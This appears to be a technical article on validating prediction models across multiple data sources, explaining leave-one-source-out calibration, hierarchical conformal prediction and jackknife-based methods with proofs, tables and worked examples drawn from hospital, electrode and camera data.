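Most of these figures measure ranking, and a model can rank patients well at a new hospital while getting their risks wrong. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports both ranking and the accuracy of predicted risks for a model tested on each hospital in turn. The AUC varied no more between hospitals than chance would produce. For the gap between average predicted risk and the actual rate, 83% of the variation between hospitals was beyond chance, although most of the variation came from one small hospital.

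*Beyond the Fold* (2026) left out each of five facial-movement datasets in turn and kept the same cut-off for deciding whether a movement was present. For one movement, the AUC stayed above 0.92 on several left-out datasets, but the F1 score, which is computed from the yes-or-no decisions, varied much more.

Coverage also depends on a fixed cut-off, so it can change when the AUC does not. You et al. multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by four, which leaves the ranking and therefore the AUC unchanged, and then recalibrated. The share of deaths that the prediction sets covered rose from 16% to 59%, while overall coverage stayed at about 90%. An analyst who wants to know the coverage at new sources therefore has to measure it there.

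### When the left-out data shift the training average

Leave-one-out validation has another bias, called distributional bias (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024, *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*). Suppose 50 of 100 patients died. When the analyst leaves one patient out, the death rate among the other 99 is 49.5% if that patient died and 50.5% if that patient survived. Many models pull their predictions towards the training average, so they give slightly lower risks to patients who died than to patients who survived.

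The shift in the training average is tiny, but it can dominate the predictions when the model has learned little else. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23. The bias also affects tuning, because models with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps them simple, make predictions closest to the training average and so appear to perform worst. Austin and colleagues correct the bias by also removing a random training patient with the opposite outcome, which keeps the training average constant. On 49 public datasets, cut down to 50 observations each, this raised the median AUC from 0.74 to 0.81.

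Leaving out a whole source can shift the average much more. If five equally large hospitals have an average death rate of 10% and one of them has a rate of 20%, leaving that one out lowers the training average to 7.5%. Whether this distorts the result depends on how the analyst combines the predictions.

- **AUC within each source.** One model makes all the predictions for a left-out hospital, so they share the same training average and the shift cannot favour one patient over another. Leinonen and colleagues averaged AUCs of this kind.
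- **AUC over all sources together.** Patients at the hospital with the most deaths get their predictions from the model with the lowest training average, which can lower the AUC. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients* pools predictions from four hospitals in this way. Its AUC was 0.753, against 0.769 on the data used to fit the model, and the shift may explain part of the drop.
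- **Errors used to set intervals.** Each error compares one prediction with its own true answer. Geras and Sutton's proof applies to averages of such errors, so the shift adds no bias beyond the pessimism of training on one source fewer.

A related problem affects R², which compares a model's squared errors with those from predicting the average. In *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026), a model that predicted head movement from IQ had a negative R² at all 19 left-out sites. Average movement differed between sites, and a model trained on other sites has no information about a new site's average. Its R² can therefore be negative even if the relation between IQ and movement is the same everywhere.

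### Testing coverage on left-out sources

Leave-one-source-out calibration uses every source to set the interval, so no source remains for checking it. A nested test solves this by repeating the whole procedure without one source:

1. Set one source aside for testing.
2. Run leave-one-source-out calibration on the remaining sources, including the training of the final model.
3. Record the share of the test source's observations that fall inside their intervals.
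4. Repeat with every other source as the test source.

With five hospitals, this requires sixteen models. Ten are trained with two hospitals left out, because the same model can be used to test on hospital A while calibrating on B and to test on B while calibrating on A. Five are trained with one hospital left out, and the last is trained on all five for actual use.

Any tuning or choice of inputs has to be redone in each round without the test source. Shukla and colleagues tuned their sepsis models this way, leaving out each of the three training studies in turn to choose the strength of regularisation. The average AUC on the held-out study rose from about 0.55 to 0.61 for the model based on individual genes, but fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for the model based on summary scores. With only three training studies, the choice of settings is itself unreliable.

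Suppose the nested test succeeds at all five sources, meaning that the intervals cover at least 90% of observations at each. If a fraction p of all possible sources would pass, and the five results were independent, the probability of five passes would be p⁵, which is 5% when p is about 0.55. Five successes out of five therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the intervals work at more than about 55% of sources. With four successes and one failure, this lower bound drops to about 34%. Raising it to 90% would require 29 successes in a row.

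The five results are not independent, because each source helps to set the intervals for the other four. Suppose the model never changes and the analyst always picks the lowest threshold that covers 90% of patients at every calibration hospital. The hospital that needs the highest threshold will then fail when it is left out, and the other four will pass. The score is four out of five whatever the data, so we learn nothing from it about these particular hospitals.

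Repeating the test with the same sources does not solve this. You et al. tested six care units in 18 arrangements but warn that these are not independent replications. They measured uncertainty by resampling whole hospitals or care units.

Coverage measured on a small source is also noisy. The smallest sepsis study had 35 patients, and at that size measured coverage has a standard error of about 5 percentage points when true coverage is 90%. A hospital that just meets the target will therefore often seem to miss it. Each source's coverage and number of patients are more informative than the number of sources that met the target.

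### Leaks between sources

All of this assumes that the left-out source is really unfamiliar to the model. If it shares information with the training sources, its errors will be too small and the intervals too narrow. The nested test can miss the problem, because the same leak makes the test source look easy as well. Leaks can take several forms:

- **Duplicate records.** Copies within one source do no harm here, because they leave the training data together, but copies in two sources do. Leinonen and colleagues found 132 recordings with exact duplicates in the Shandong source. They could not check the other four in the same way because those lacked patient identifiers.
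- **Databases with a common origin.** Several of the public electrocardiogram databases came in related pairs, such as PTB and PTB-XL. The researchers merged each pair into one source. Otherwise, leaving out one database would have kept its sibling in the training data.
- **Shared patients.** Someone who transfers between hospitals can appear in the records of both.
- **Shared annotators or labels.** If the same people or software label two sources, a model can learn their habits at one and get credit for them at the other. The Shandong data did not record whether abnormal electrocardiograms showed sinus rhythm, so Leinonen and colleagues filled in that label with a model trained on the other four sources. When Shandong was the test source, some of its "true" answers therefore came from patterns in the training sources.
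- **Shared preprocessing.** Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn against choosing inputs or normalising data before the split. Shukla and colleagues scaled each patient's data separately, which avoids one such leak. But they kept only the genes measured in all four studies, so the held-out study still helped to determine the inputs.

Sources can also be too similar without sharing any records. The seven hospitals in the respiratory study were all in one Chinese province and followed the same surveillance protocol and laboratory procedures, so the researchers call their test "quasi-external". In the electrocardiogram data, about 71% of recordings came from China. Leaving out one Chinese source still leaves two others for training, so it is a poor test of how the model would do in a country with no data in the training set.

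## Under what assumptions does leave-one-source-out calibration guarantee coverage on a new source?

Statisticians have proved coverage guarantees for several methods closely related to leave-one-source-out calibration, but not for the usual version. All the proofs assume that the new source is exchangeable with the known ones. The methods differ in how they combine errors from different sources. Some guarantee coverage for a single observation, and others for most of the observations in a new source.

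### Hierarchical exchangeability

Let D₁, …, Dₘ be the data from the m known sources and Dₘ₊₁ the data from the new one. Each is a list of observations, and the lists can have different lengths. Lee and colleagues call the m + 1 lists hierarchically exchangeable if two conditions hold:

- **Between sources.** For every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to m + 1, the lists (D_σ(1), …, D_σ(m+1)) have the same joint distribution as (D₁, …, Dₘ₊₁).
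- **Within each source.** Given the length of a list, reordering the observations in it leaves the joint distribution of all the data unchanged.

Data of this kind arise when someone draws hospitals at random from a national register and then draws patients at random within each hospital. The hospitals may differ greatly in patients, equipment and outcomes, as long as the new hospital is no more likely than any of the others to be the unusual one. This condition fails if the developers collect data at university hospitals that volunteered and then sell the model to rural clinics.

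The condition also applies to the length of each list, because the length is part of the data. Lee and colleagues allow a source's size to depend on its distribution, for example because large hospitals treat sicker patients, but the new source must then follow the same pattern. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, assume instead that a source's size is independent of its distribution. When the guarantee concerns one observation from the new source, the rest of that source's list need not be observed.

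An analyst who already has a few answers from the new hospital cannot simply add them to the calibration data, because the lists would no longer be exchangeable. As Mallick and colleagues point out, the number of early answers depends on when the analyst wants a prediction, while the sizes of the other sources are determined differently.

### One observation from each source

The simplest valid method is to draw one observation at random from each source and discard the others (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018, *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*). With one observation per source, the rank argument applies again and guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

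This method, single subsampling, gives unstable intervals. Dunn and colleagues applied it 1,000 times to one simulated dataset with 100 sources of 100 observations each. The lower end of the 90% interval at a fixed input ranged from −3.7 to −1.2, depending only on which observations they drew.

They proposed three other methods that use more of the data:

- **Repeated subsampling** draws many such subsamples. For each one, it computes a p-value for every candidate answer, which is the share of scores at least as large as the candidate's, counting the candidate itself. The prediction set contains the answers whose average p-value is high enough. With 100 subsamples, the upper end of the interval in the same test ranged only from 2.4 to 2.7. An average of valid p-values is itself valid only after doubling, so Dunn and colleagues could prove coverage of just 1 − 2α, although in simulations it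 was close to 1 − α or higher.
- **CDF pooling** works out, for each source, the share of scores below every possible threshold, and averages these shares over sources. The threshold is the lowest value at which the average reaches 1 − α. Dunn and colleagues proved that coverage approaches 1 − α as the number of sources grows, provided the answers are continuous.
- **Double conformal** takes a high quantile of the scores within each source and then a high quantile of those quantiles. It allows an error of α/2 at each stage. Coverage is at least 1 − α, but usually much higher than the user asked for.

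### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Lee and colleagues developed a method, hierarchical conformal prediction, that uses every observation and still guarantees 1 − α for any number of sources. It requires separate sources for training and calibration:

1. Train a model on some of the sources and fix the score.
2. Compute the score of every observation in the other K sources, which serve for calibration.
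3. Give each calibration source a weight of 1/(K + 1) and share it equally among the source's observations. An observation in a source of size nₖ therefore gets a weight of 1/((K + 1)nₖ).
4. Give the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) to an imaginary score of infinity.
5. Take as the threshold T the smallest value at which the scores up to and including it carry a total weight of at least 1 − α.

The weight at infinity represents the new source, whose scores are unknown. With 19 calibration hospitals and a 90% target, each hospital has a weight of 5%, and so does infinity. The threshold must cover 90% of the total weight, which is 94.7% of the weight on actual scores. With K calibration sources, as Mallick and colleagues note, this allowance raises the level by (1 − α)/K, so the intervals can be too wide when K is small. If every source has exactly one observation, the method is the same as split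 conformal prediction.

Under hierarchical exchangeability, the coverage of one observation from the new source satisfies

**1 − α ≤ P(the prediction set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 2/(K + 1)**

The upper bound also requires that scores from different sources never tie.

The proof first assumes that the analyst can also see the new source's scores. Let q be the threshold computed from all K + 1 sources, with weight 1/(K + 1) on each source and no weight at infinity.

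- By the definition of q, the share of scores at or below q, averaged over the K + 1 sources, is at least 1 − α. This is true of any data.
- Reordering the observations within a source does not change q. The new observation is therefore as likely to score at or below q as any other in its source, and this probability equals the expected share of such scores in the new source.
- Reordering the sources does not change q either, so the expected share is the same for every source. It must then equal the expected average, which is at least 1 − α.
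- The actual threshold T replaces the new source's scores with infinity. This can only raise the threshold, so T is at least q and coverage is at least 1 − α.

For the upper bound, moving a weight of 1/(K + 1) to infinity raises the threshold no more than increasing the required level by 1/(K + 1) would. A single score value can also carry a weight of up to 1/(K + 1), so the threshold may overshoot the required level by up to another 1/(K + 1).

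This framework also covers two of the older methods. CDF pooling is hierarchical conformal prediction without the weight at infinity, and Lee and colleagues use this to prove that its coverage is at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1). Repeated subsampling is hierarchical conformal prediction applied to resampled data, so under hierarchical exchangeability its coverage is at least 1 − α. This is stronger than the 1 − 2α bound, but it requires exchangeable source sizes, which the 1 − 2α bound does not.

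Lee and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with an 80% target, over 500 runs. They used half of the sources for training and half for calibration.

| Method | Coverage, 10 calibration sources of 2 observations | Average width | Coverage, 50 calibration sources of 5 observations | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
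| CDF pooling | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| Double conformal | 89.4% | 5.75 | 96.3% | 6.34 |
| Single subsampling | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

Leaving out the weight at infinity reduced coverage by about nine percentage points with 10 calibration sources but by less than two with 50. Single subsampling had good average coverage, but its coverage varied more between runs. With 50 calibration sources, the standard deviation was about 5.6 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for hierarchical conformal prediction.

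### The hierarchical jackknife+

Hierarchical conformal prediction cannot use the calibration sources for training, which is expensive when there are few sources. Lee and colleagues also describe a method that leaves out one source at a time, the hierarchical jackknife+. It is the closest relative of the usual recipe with a proven guarantee for a single observation:

1. For each source k, train a model f₋ₖ on the other m − 1 sources.
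2. Compute the error Rₖᵢ = |Yₖᵢ − f₋ₖ(Xₖᵢ)| for every observation i in source k.
3. For a new input x, compute a lower value f₋ₖ(x) − Rₖᵢ and an upper value f₋ₖ(x) + Rₖᵢ for every observation in every source.
4. Give each value a weight of 1/((m + 1)nₖ). Put the remaining 1/(m + 1) at minus infinity for the lower values and at plus infinity for the upper values.
5. Count the weight of the lower values from minus infinity upwards. The interval starts where this weight first exceeds α. Count the upper values in the same way, and end the interval where their weight first reaches 1 − α.

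Each error is added to and subtracted from the prediction of the model that made it. Suppose the model trained without hospital 3 predicts a stay of 7 days for a new patient, and its error on one patient at hospital 3 was 2 days. That hospital 3 patient contributes a lower value of 5 days and an upper value of 9. The usual method would instead add the 2 days to the final model's prediction and subtract them from it.

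If the data are hierarchically exchangeable and the training algorithm ignores the order of the sources and of the observations within them, this interval covers one new observation with probability at least 1 − 2α. Setting α = 0.1 therefore guarantees at least 80% coverage, and a guarantee of at least 90% requires α = 0.05.

The factor of two comes from how the proof compares observations. The proof again assumes that the new source's data are available. It compares two observations from different sources by training a model without either source and checking which observation has the larger error. An observation is called strange if it has the larger error in comparisons with observations that carry at least 1 − α of the total weight.

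Let s be the total weight of the strange observations. At most one observation in each pair can have the larger error, so an average strange observation does not have the larger error against strange observations with a total weight of at least s/2. But the observations against which any strange observation does not have the larger error have a total weight of at most α. So s/2 is at most α, and s is at most 2α. By hierarchical exchangeability, the probability that the new observation is strange equals the expected value of s, which is also at most 2α.

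The last step is to show that the new observation is strange if its answer falls outside the interval. Suppose the answer lies above the upper end. Then it exceeds f₋ₖ(x) + Rₖᵢ for observations with a total weight of at least 1 − α. In each of these comparisons, the new observation's error is larger than Rₖᵢ under f₋ₖ, a model trained without source k and without the new source. The argument for the lower end is the same.

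For ordinary exchangeable data, the factor of two in the jackknife+ coverage guarantee cannot be removed without further assumptions, but Dunn and colleagues note that coverage in practice is usually close to 1 − α.

### Coverage for most of a new source

If coverage of a single observation from a new source is 90%, the expected miss rate in a new source is 10%. By Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, up to half of new sources could have a miss rate of 20% or more.

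The stricter guarantee, (α, δ)-coverage, limits how often this happens. Let C(x) be the prediction set for input x, and let n be the number of observations in the new source. Duchi and colleagues require that

**P( (1/n) · #{j : Yⱼ is in C(Xⱼ)} ≥ 1 − α ) ≥ 1 − δ**

where # counts the observations in the new source that fall inside their sets. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, at least 90% of patients must be covered at a new hospital with a probability of at least 80%. The probability is taken over the draw of all the sources, both known and new.

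This definition requires only that whole sources be exchangeable. The observations within a source can depend on each other in any way, so successive readings from one electrode may be correlated.

The two kinds of guarantee can be converted into each other, with some loss. A method with (α, δ)-coverage covers a random observation from the new source with probability at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), which is 90.25% when α = δ = 0.05. In the other direction, Markov's inequality shows that 99% coverage of a single observation is enough for (0.1, 0.1)-coverage. This conversion is inefficient because it requires running the single-observation method at the 99% level.

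Lee and colleagues found a guarantee between the two for repeated measurements, where each source is a single input with several answers, such as a patient with several blood pressure readings. Their method takes the smaller of the two scores for every pair of answers from one source. It gives each source the same total weight, adds the usual weight at infinity, and sets the threshold at the 1 − α² level. The probability of missing two answers from the same new source is then at most α². The two misses are independent given the source, so this probability equals the expected square of the source's miss rate. The chance that a source has a miss rate of 2α or more is therefore at most a quarter, instead of a half.

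How much the intervals widen depends on the model. Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated forecasts of a chaotic system used to study climate prediction. For a short forecast, the average interval width rose only from 1.49 to 1.58. For a forecast ten times as far ahead, it more than doubled, from 10.4 to 22.0. For these longer forecasts, the intervals from ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction nearly always missed for some starting conditions and almost never for others.

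### A quantile of quantiles

To achieve (α, δ)-coverage, Duchi and colleagues reduce each source to one number and then treat these numbers as exchangeable observations. Their multi-environment split conformal method has four steps:

1. Divide the sources at random into training sources and K calibration sources, and train a model f on the training sources.
2. Compute the absolute errors of f on each calibration source. For source i, with nᵢ observations, let Sᵢ be the ⌈(1 − α)(nᵢ + 1)⌉-th smallest error.
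3. Let q be the ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉-th smallest of S₁, …, S_K.
4. For an input x from the new source, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

Suppose nine calibration hospitals have Sᵢ values of 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3, 4.9 and 7.5 days. If δ is 0.2, q is the eighth smallest value, 4.9 days. If δ is 0.1, q is the largest, 7.5 days, so the width of every interval depends on a single unusual hospital.

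To prove this, let S_new be the same quantile of the errors at the new source. Since the sources are exchangeable, so are S₁, …, S_K and S_new, and by the rank argument S_new is at most q with probability at least 1 − δ. When it is, at least a fraction 1 − α of the errors at the new source are no larger than q, so the intervals cover at least that fraction of its observations. If no two sources have the same quantile, the probability that S_new is at most q exceeds 1 − δ by no more than 1/(K + 1).

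The double conformal method has the same structure, with α/2 in place of both α and δ. It covers a single observation too often because its construction meets a stricter requirement than the user asked for.

### The jackknife-minmax

The multi-environment jackknife-minmax gives the same guarantee without setting sources aside:

1. For each source i, train a model f₋ᵢ on the other m − 1 sources and compute its absolute errors on source i.
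2. Let Sᵢ be the ⌈(1 − α)(nᵢ + 1)⌉-th smallest of these errors.
3. Let q be the ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of S₁, …, Sₘ.
4. For a new input x, return the interval from minᵢ f₋ᵢ(x) − q to maxᵢ f₋ᵢ(x) + q.

With five hospitals, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the rank in step 3 is ⌈0.8 × 6⌉ = 5, so q is the largest of the five quantiles. If q is 5.2 days and the five models predict stays of 5.6, 5.8, 6.0, 6.1 and 6.7 days for a new patient, the interval runs from 0.4 to 11.9 days. It is 11.5 days wide, of which 1.1 days come from disagreement between the models.

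The proof counts "strange" sources. Suppose we have data from all m + 1 sources and, for each pair of sources, train a model on the other m − 1. Each source then has m error quantiles, one for each other source left out with it. Call the smallest of these the source's floor. Source i beats source k if i's floor is larger than k's error quantile under the model trained without i and k. A source is strange if it beats at least (1 − δ)(m + 1) sources.

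- **At most δ(m + 1) sources are strange.** Take the strange source with the lowest floor. It cannot beat any other strange source, because all their quantiles are at least as high as their own floors, which are no lower than its floor. Nor can it beat itself. It can therefore beat only sources that are not strange, and there must be at least (1 − δ)(m + 1) of those.
- **The new source is strange with probability at most δ.** This follows because the sources are exchangeable.
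- **If coverage fails at the new source, it is strange.** In that case, too many of its observations lie more than q away from the predictions of all m models. Its error quantile is then above q under every one of these models, and so is its floor. By the definition of q, at least (1 − δ)(m + 1) of the known sources have Sᵢ ≤ q, and the new source beats all of them.

The factor of two does not appear here because each source has a single floor, so the sources can be ranked by their floors. In the jackknife+ proof, observation A can have a larger error than B, B than C, and C than A, so the observations may not have a consistent ranking.

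Duchi and colleagues also tried a less conservative variant modelled on the jackknife+. Instead of using the lowest and highest predictions, it takes quantiles across sources of f₋ᵢ(x) − Sᵢ and f₋ᵢ(x) + Sᵢ. They tested it with α = 0.05 on data from electrodes that measure dopamine, treating each electrode as a source. The intervals were narrower, but the share of new electrodes with enough coverage fell below 1 − δ, except when they set 1 − δ high.

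With the jackknife-minmax, every missed observation is more than q away from all m predictions. With the variant, however, one patient's answer can lie outside the range set by hospitals A to D and another's outside the range set by hospitals B to E. Many such misses can add up to poor coverage even if the new hospital is not unusual compared with any fixed group of hospitals.

### Where the usual recipe departs from the proven methods

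The usual leave-one-source-out procedure differs from the methods proven to guarantee coverage in how it weights the sources, how it accounts for the unseen source, and which model's predictions it uses.

| Method | Centre of the interval | How it combines errors | Proven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | Final model | One list, equal weight per observation | None |
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | One model, trained on separate sources | Equal weight per source, and the same weight at infinity | 1 − α for one observation |
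| Hierarchical jackknife+ | Leave-one-out models | Equal weight per source, and the same weight at infinity | 1 − 2α for one observation |
| Multi-environment split conformal | One model, trained on separate sources | Quantile within each source, then across sources | (α, δ)-coverage |
| Jackknife-minmax | Leave-one-out models | Quantile within each source, then across sources | (α, δ)-coverage |

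**Equal weight per source.** When errors are pooled in a single list, each source counts in proportion to its size. Suppose ten hospitals supply 10,000 errors, 9,100 from one large hospital and 100 from each of nine small ones. Hospital offsets and patient noise each follow N(0, 1), as in the earlier example. The large hospital has an offset of 0. The nine small ones are representative of all hospitals, so their combined signed errors follow N(0, 2). The target coverage is 90%.

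| Weight of the errors | Interval | Average coverage at new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal per patient, as in the usual recipe | ±1.71 days | 77% |
| Equal per hospital | ±2.27 days | 89% |
| Equal per hospital, with 1/11 at infinity | ±3.59 days | 99% |

The usual recipe gives almost the same interval as pooled calibration, even though the analyst left out each hospital in turn. The result depends mainly on the peculiarities of the large hospital. If that hospital had an offset of 2 days, the interval would be ±3.24 days and coverage would be 98%.

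Dunn and colleagues simulated a similar imbalance, with one source of 1,000 observations and all the others of 5. The variance was 100 between sources and 0.1 within them. With 20 sources, the large one held 91% of the observations. CDF pooling weights sources equally but has no allowance for the new one. Its coverage was only about five percentage points below the 90% target with at least 20 sources. Single and repeated subsampling usually met the target.

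Weighting sources equally and weighting them by size give the same result when all sources are the same size. The results also tend to agree when there are many sources, none dominates, and size is unrelated to error. But if large hospitals have smaller errors, pooling all errors in a single list, which weights hospitals by size, gives intervals that are too narrow for a typical new hospital, and adding hospitals does not fix this. A health ministry might still prefer to weight by size if it cares about coverage averaged over patients rather than hospitals.

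The "+ 1" in the usual recipe's rank, ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, allows for one unseen observation, but the analyst is missing a whole source. With five hospitals of 200 patients each, the usual recipe puts a weight of 1/1,001 at infinity, whereas allowing for an unseen hospital would put 1/6 there.

Lee and colleagues' result for CDF pooling shows how far guaranteed coverage can fall when the weight at infinity is omitted, the model is fixed and the sources have equal weights. With a 90% target, it drops to 75% for five calibration sources, 82% for ten and 88% for fifty. If the full weight is included, the interval at the same target is infinite with fewer than nine sources, because the weight at infinity is then more than 10%.

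Leave-one-source-out calibration measures the errors of m models, each trained without one source, but then predicts with a different model trained on all m sources, so it cannot guarantee coverage for every training algorithm. Suppose an algorithm predicts well when trained on an even number of sources but always predicts a stay of 1,000 days when the number is odd. With five hospitals, each leave-one-out model trains on four and makes small errors, so the margin is narrow. The final model trains on all five, and its intervals never contain the true length of stay. The jackknife+ and the jackknife-minmax keep their guarantees even here, because they build intervals from the leave-one-out models' own predictions and never use the final model.

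Real algorithms are rarely so erratic, and an analyst can check how much the models disagree. For a new input x, let g(x) be the largest difference between the final model's prediction f(x) and any of the m leave-one-source-out predictions. If q is the jackknife-minmax margin, the interval f(x) ± (q + g(x)) contains the jackknife-minmax interval and so has (α, δ)-coverage. If q is instead the 1 − α quantile of the leave-one-source-out errors, with total weight 1/(m + 1) on each source's errors and 1/(m + 1) at infinity, the interval contains the hierarchical jackknife+ interval and so covers one observation with probability at least 1 − 2α.

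In the example with five hospitals and q = 5.2 days, suppose the final model predicts 6.1 days. The largest difference from a leave-one-out prediction is 0.6 days. Adding this correction to q gives an interval from 0.3 to 11.9 days, only 0.1 days wider than the jackknife-minmax interval. If the five models' predictions differed by several days, the correction would be much larger and leaving it out would be riskier.

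## How many sources are needed, and how wide do the intervals become?

The number of sources, not observations, determines whether a valid interval is finite and strongly affects its width. Once each source has a moderate number of observations, adding more helps little. Dunn and colleagues simulated sources with 40, 100 and 1,000 observations each, and coverage and interval width were almost the same at all three sizes.

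### The smallest number of sources

With K calibration sources, hierarchical conformal prediction leaves a weight of K/(K + 1) for the actual scores and puts the rest at infinity. The threshold is finite only if the weight on the actual scores is at least 1 − α, which means that

**K ≥ 1/α − 1**

A 90% target therefore requires nine calibration sources, a 95% target requires 19, and a 99% target requires 99. Mallick and colleagues simulated ten calibration sources with 21 observations each, and every interval was infinite at a 95% target.

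The jackknife-minmax method takes the ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of m error quantiles, one from each source. This rank is at most m only if δ ≥ 1/(m + 1). With five hospitals, δ cannot be lower than 1/6, so the guaranteed probability of adequate coverage at a new hospital is at most 83%. The multi-environment split method has the same limit, but only its calibration sources count towards m.

| Method | Sources for a 90% guarantee | Sources for a 95% guarantee | Observations per source |
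|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical conformal prediction | 9, plus some for training | 19, plus some for training | 1 |
| Hierarchical jackknife+ | 19 | 39 | 1 |
| Multi-environment split conformal | 9, plus some for training | 19, plus some for training | 1/α − 1 |
| Jackknife-minmax | 9 | 19 | 1/α − 1 |

For the last two methods, the guarantee in the table is 1 − δ, the probability that a new source gets adequate coverage. These methods also need enough observations in each source to compute a quantile, at least nine if α is 0.1. The jackknife+ needs more sources because its proven coverage is only 1 − 2α.

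The usual leave-one-source-out procedure has no such minimum number of sources. It returns a finite interval even with two hospitals, because its adjustment for unseen data depends on the number of patients rather than the number of hospitals. The analyst therefore gets no warning when there are too few sources.

When there are few sources, the possible coverage levels are also far apart. Dunn and colleagues used reaction times from 18 commercial drivers, measured on nine days of restricted sleep. They treated each driver as a source, held out each one in turn, and set intervals from the other 17. With targets of 90%, 85% and 80%, single subsampling had average coverage of 94%, 89% and 83%. These figures match the rank argument, since coverage with 17 scores can only be a multiple of 1/18, and the smallest multiples that meet the targets are 17/18, 16/18 and 15/18. CDF pooling, which does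 not account for the driver being unseen, covered 87% with the 90% target.

### How the width changes as sources are added

With the minimum number of sources, the interval is finite but often very wide. To make up for the weight at infinity, hierarchical conformal prediction has to cover a share (1 − α)(K + 1)/K of the weight on the known scores. The table applies this to the earlier hospital example, assuming that the model is fixed and that the known hospitals are representative and have many patients.

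| Calibration hospitals | Share of known scores to cover, for a 90% target | Interval, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | Set by the largest error |
| 10 | 99% | ±3.64 |
| 19 | 94.7% | ±2.74 |
| 50 | 91.8% | ±2.46 |
| 100 | 90.9% | ±2.39 |
| No limit | 90% | ±2.33 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the first few hospitals above the minimum. After about 50 hospitals, the width hardly changes, because the remaining width reflects real variation between hospitals and patients. Only a better model or information about the new hospital can narrow the intervals further.

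With exactly nine hospitals, adding patients at each hospital makes the interval wider. The threshold is the largest error among all calibration patients, which tends to grow as patients are added. In the example, the median threshold is about 3.9 days with 20 patients per hospital and 5.3 days with 2,000.

In a test on real data, Mallick and colleagues drew 20 areas of California in each of 1,000 trials and predicted the annual income of a recent immigrant in another area. With a 90% target, hierarchical conformal prediction covered 98.3% of incomes, but its intervals were $531,277 wide on average. If they calibrated on 10 of the 20 areas, the same split as in their simulations, the threshold had to cover 99% of the weight on the known errors. Incomes are very skewed, so the 99th percentile of the errors is probably far above the 90th.

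### The guarantee averages over the sources collected

Suppose an analyst has enough sources and the guarantee holds with δ = 0.2. The resulting 80% guarantee is an average over all the collections of hospitals the analyst might have drawn, so the intervals built from one collection may give adequate coverage at fewer than 80% of future hospitals. For example, if the collection contains only easy hospitals, the intervals will be too narrow at many others.

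We can calculate how much this matters for the multi-environment split method, assuming that the sources are independent and their error quantiles have a continuous distribution function F. The margin q is the k-th smallest of the K calibration quantiles, where k = ⌈(1 − δ)(K + 1)⌉. A future source gets adequate coverage if its own error quantile is at most q, so the share of future sources with adequate coverage is F(q). Applying F to each calibration quantile gives K independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the k-th smallest of them, so it has a **Beta(k, K + 1 − k)** distribution. This is the earlier result for calibration patients, with sources in place of patients.

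With ten calibration sources and δ = 0.2, k is ⌈8.8⌉ = 9 and the distribution is Beta(9, 2). Its mean is 9/11, or 82%, which satisfies the guarantee. But the share is below 70% exactly when at least nine of ten uniform numbers are below 0.7, and the probability of that is

10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.15

There is about a 15% chance that fewer than 70% of new sources get adequate coverage, and about a 38% chance that fewer than the promised 80% do.

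| Calibration sources, with δ = 0.2 | Average share of new sources with adequate coverage | Chance that the share is below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 24% |
| 10 | 82% | 15% |
| 19 | 80% | 13% |
| 49 | 80% | 5% |
| 99 | 80% | 1% |

An analyst with only ten calibration sources can reduce the risk by choosing δ = 0.1. The margin is then the largest of the ten quantiles, the distribution is Beta(10, 1), and the chance of a share below 70% falls to about 3%. However, the interval is wider and depends on a single source.

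The Beta distribution does not apply exactly to the jackknife-minmax. The method's error quantiles come from different models that share training data, and the range of the models' predictions also widens the intervals.

### Five electrodes and fifty cameras

Duchi and colleagues compared the split method with the jackknife-minmax on two real datasets, one with few sources and one with many.

The first came from electrodes that measure dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. Scientists exposed 15 electrodes to known concentrations of dopamine and recorded the current at 1,000 voltages, which gave about 20,000 observations per electrode. The researchers predicted the concentration, between 0 and 2,000 nanomolar, from the currents using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the coefficients small. In each of 100 repetitions, they picked five electrodes at random to build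 the intervals and tested the intervals on the other ten. An electrode passed if the intervals covered at least 95% of its observations.

Both methods achieved the target share of passing electrodes, but the jackknife-minmax tended to give narrower intervals. The split method divided the five electrodes between training and calibration, leaving only two or three for each. The jackknife-minmax trained each model on four electrodes and calibrated on the errors from all five.

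At small values of δ, the interval became the whole range from 0 to 2,000. Duchi and colleagues therefore fixed δ at 0.33 when they varied α. This agrees with the minimum derived above, because δ cannot be below 1/3 with two calibration electrodes. The jackknife-minmax could use a δ as low as 1/6. The roughly 100,000 observations from the five electrodes did not change either limit.

The second dataset contained wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. Lighting, angle, background and the animals that pass vary from camera to camera. After removing cameras with 100 images or fewer and rare labels, the researchers had 219 cameras, 57 labels and an average of 874 images per camera. In each of 20 repetitions, they used 50 cameras to build prediction sets and the other 169 to test them. The model was ResNet-50, a neural network for images.

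This time the split method gave smaller sets. Half of the 50 cameras were enough to train a reasonable model, and the other 25 allowed values of δ down to 1/26. The jackknife-minmax had more data for both training and calibration, but its prediction set includes every label that any of its 50 models would include, so one unusual model can add a label. With δ fixed at 0.33 and α varied, however, the jackknife-minmax sets were only slightly larger. The jackknife-minmax also requires training 50 neural networks instead of one.

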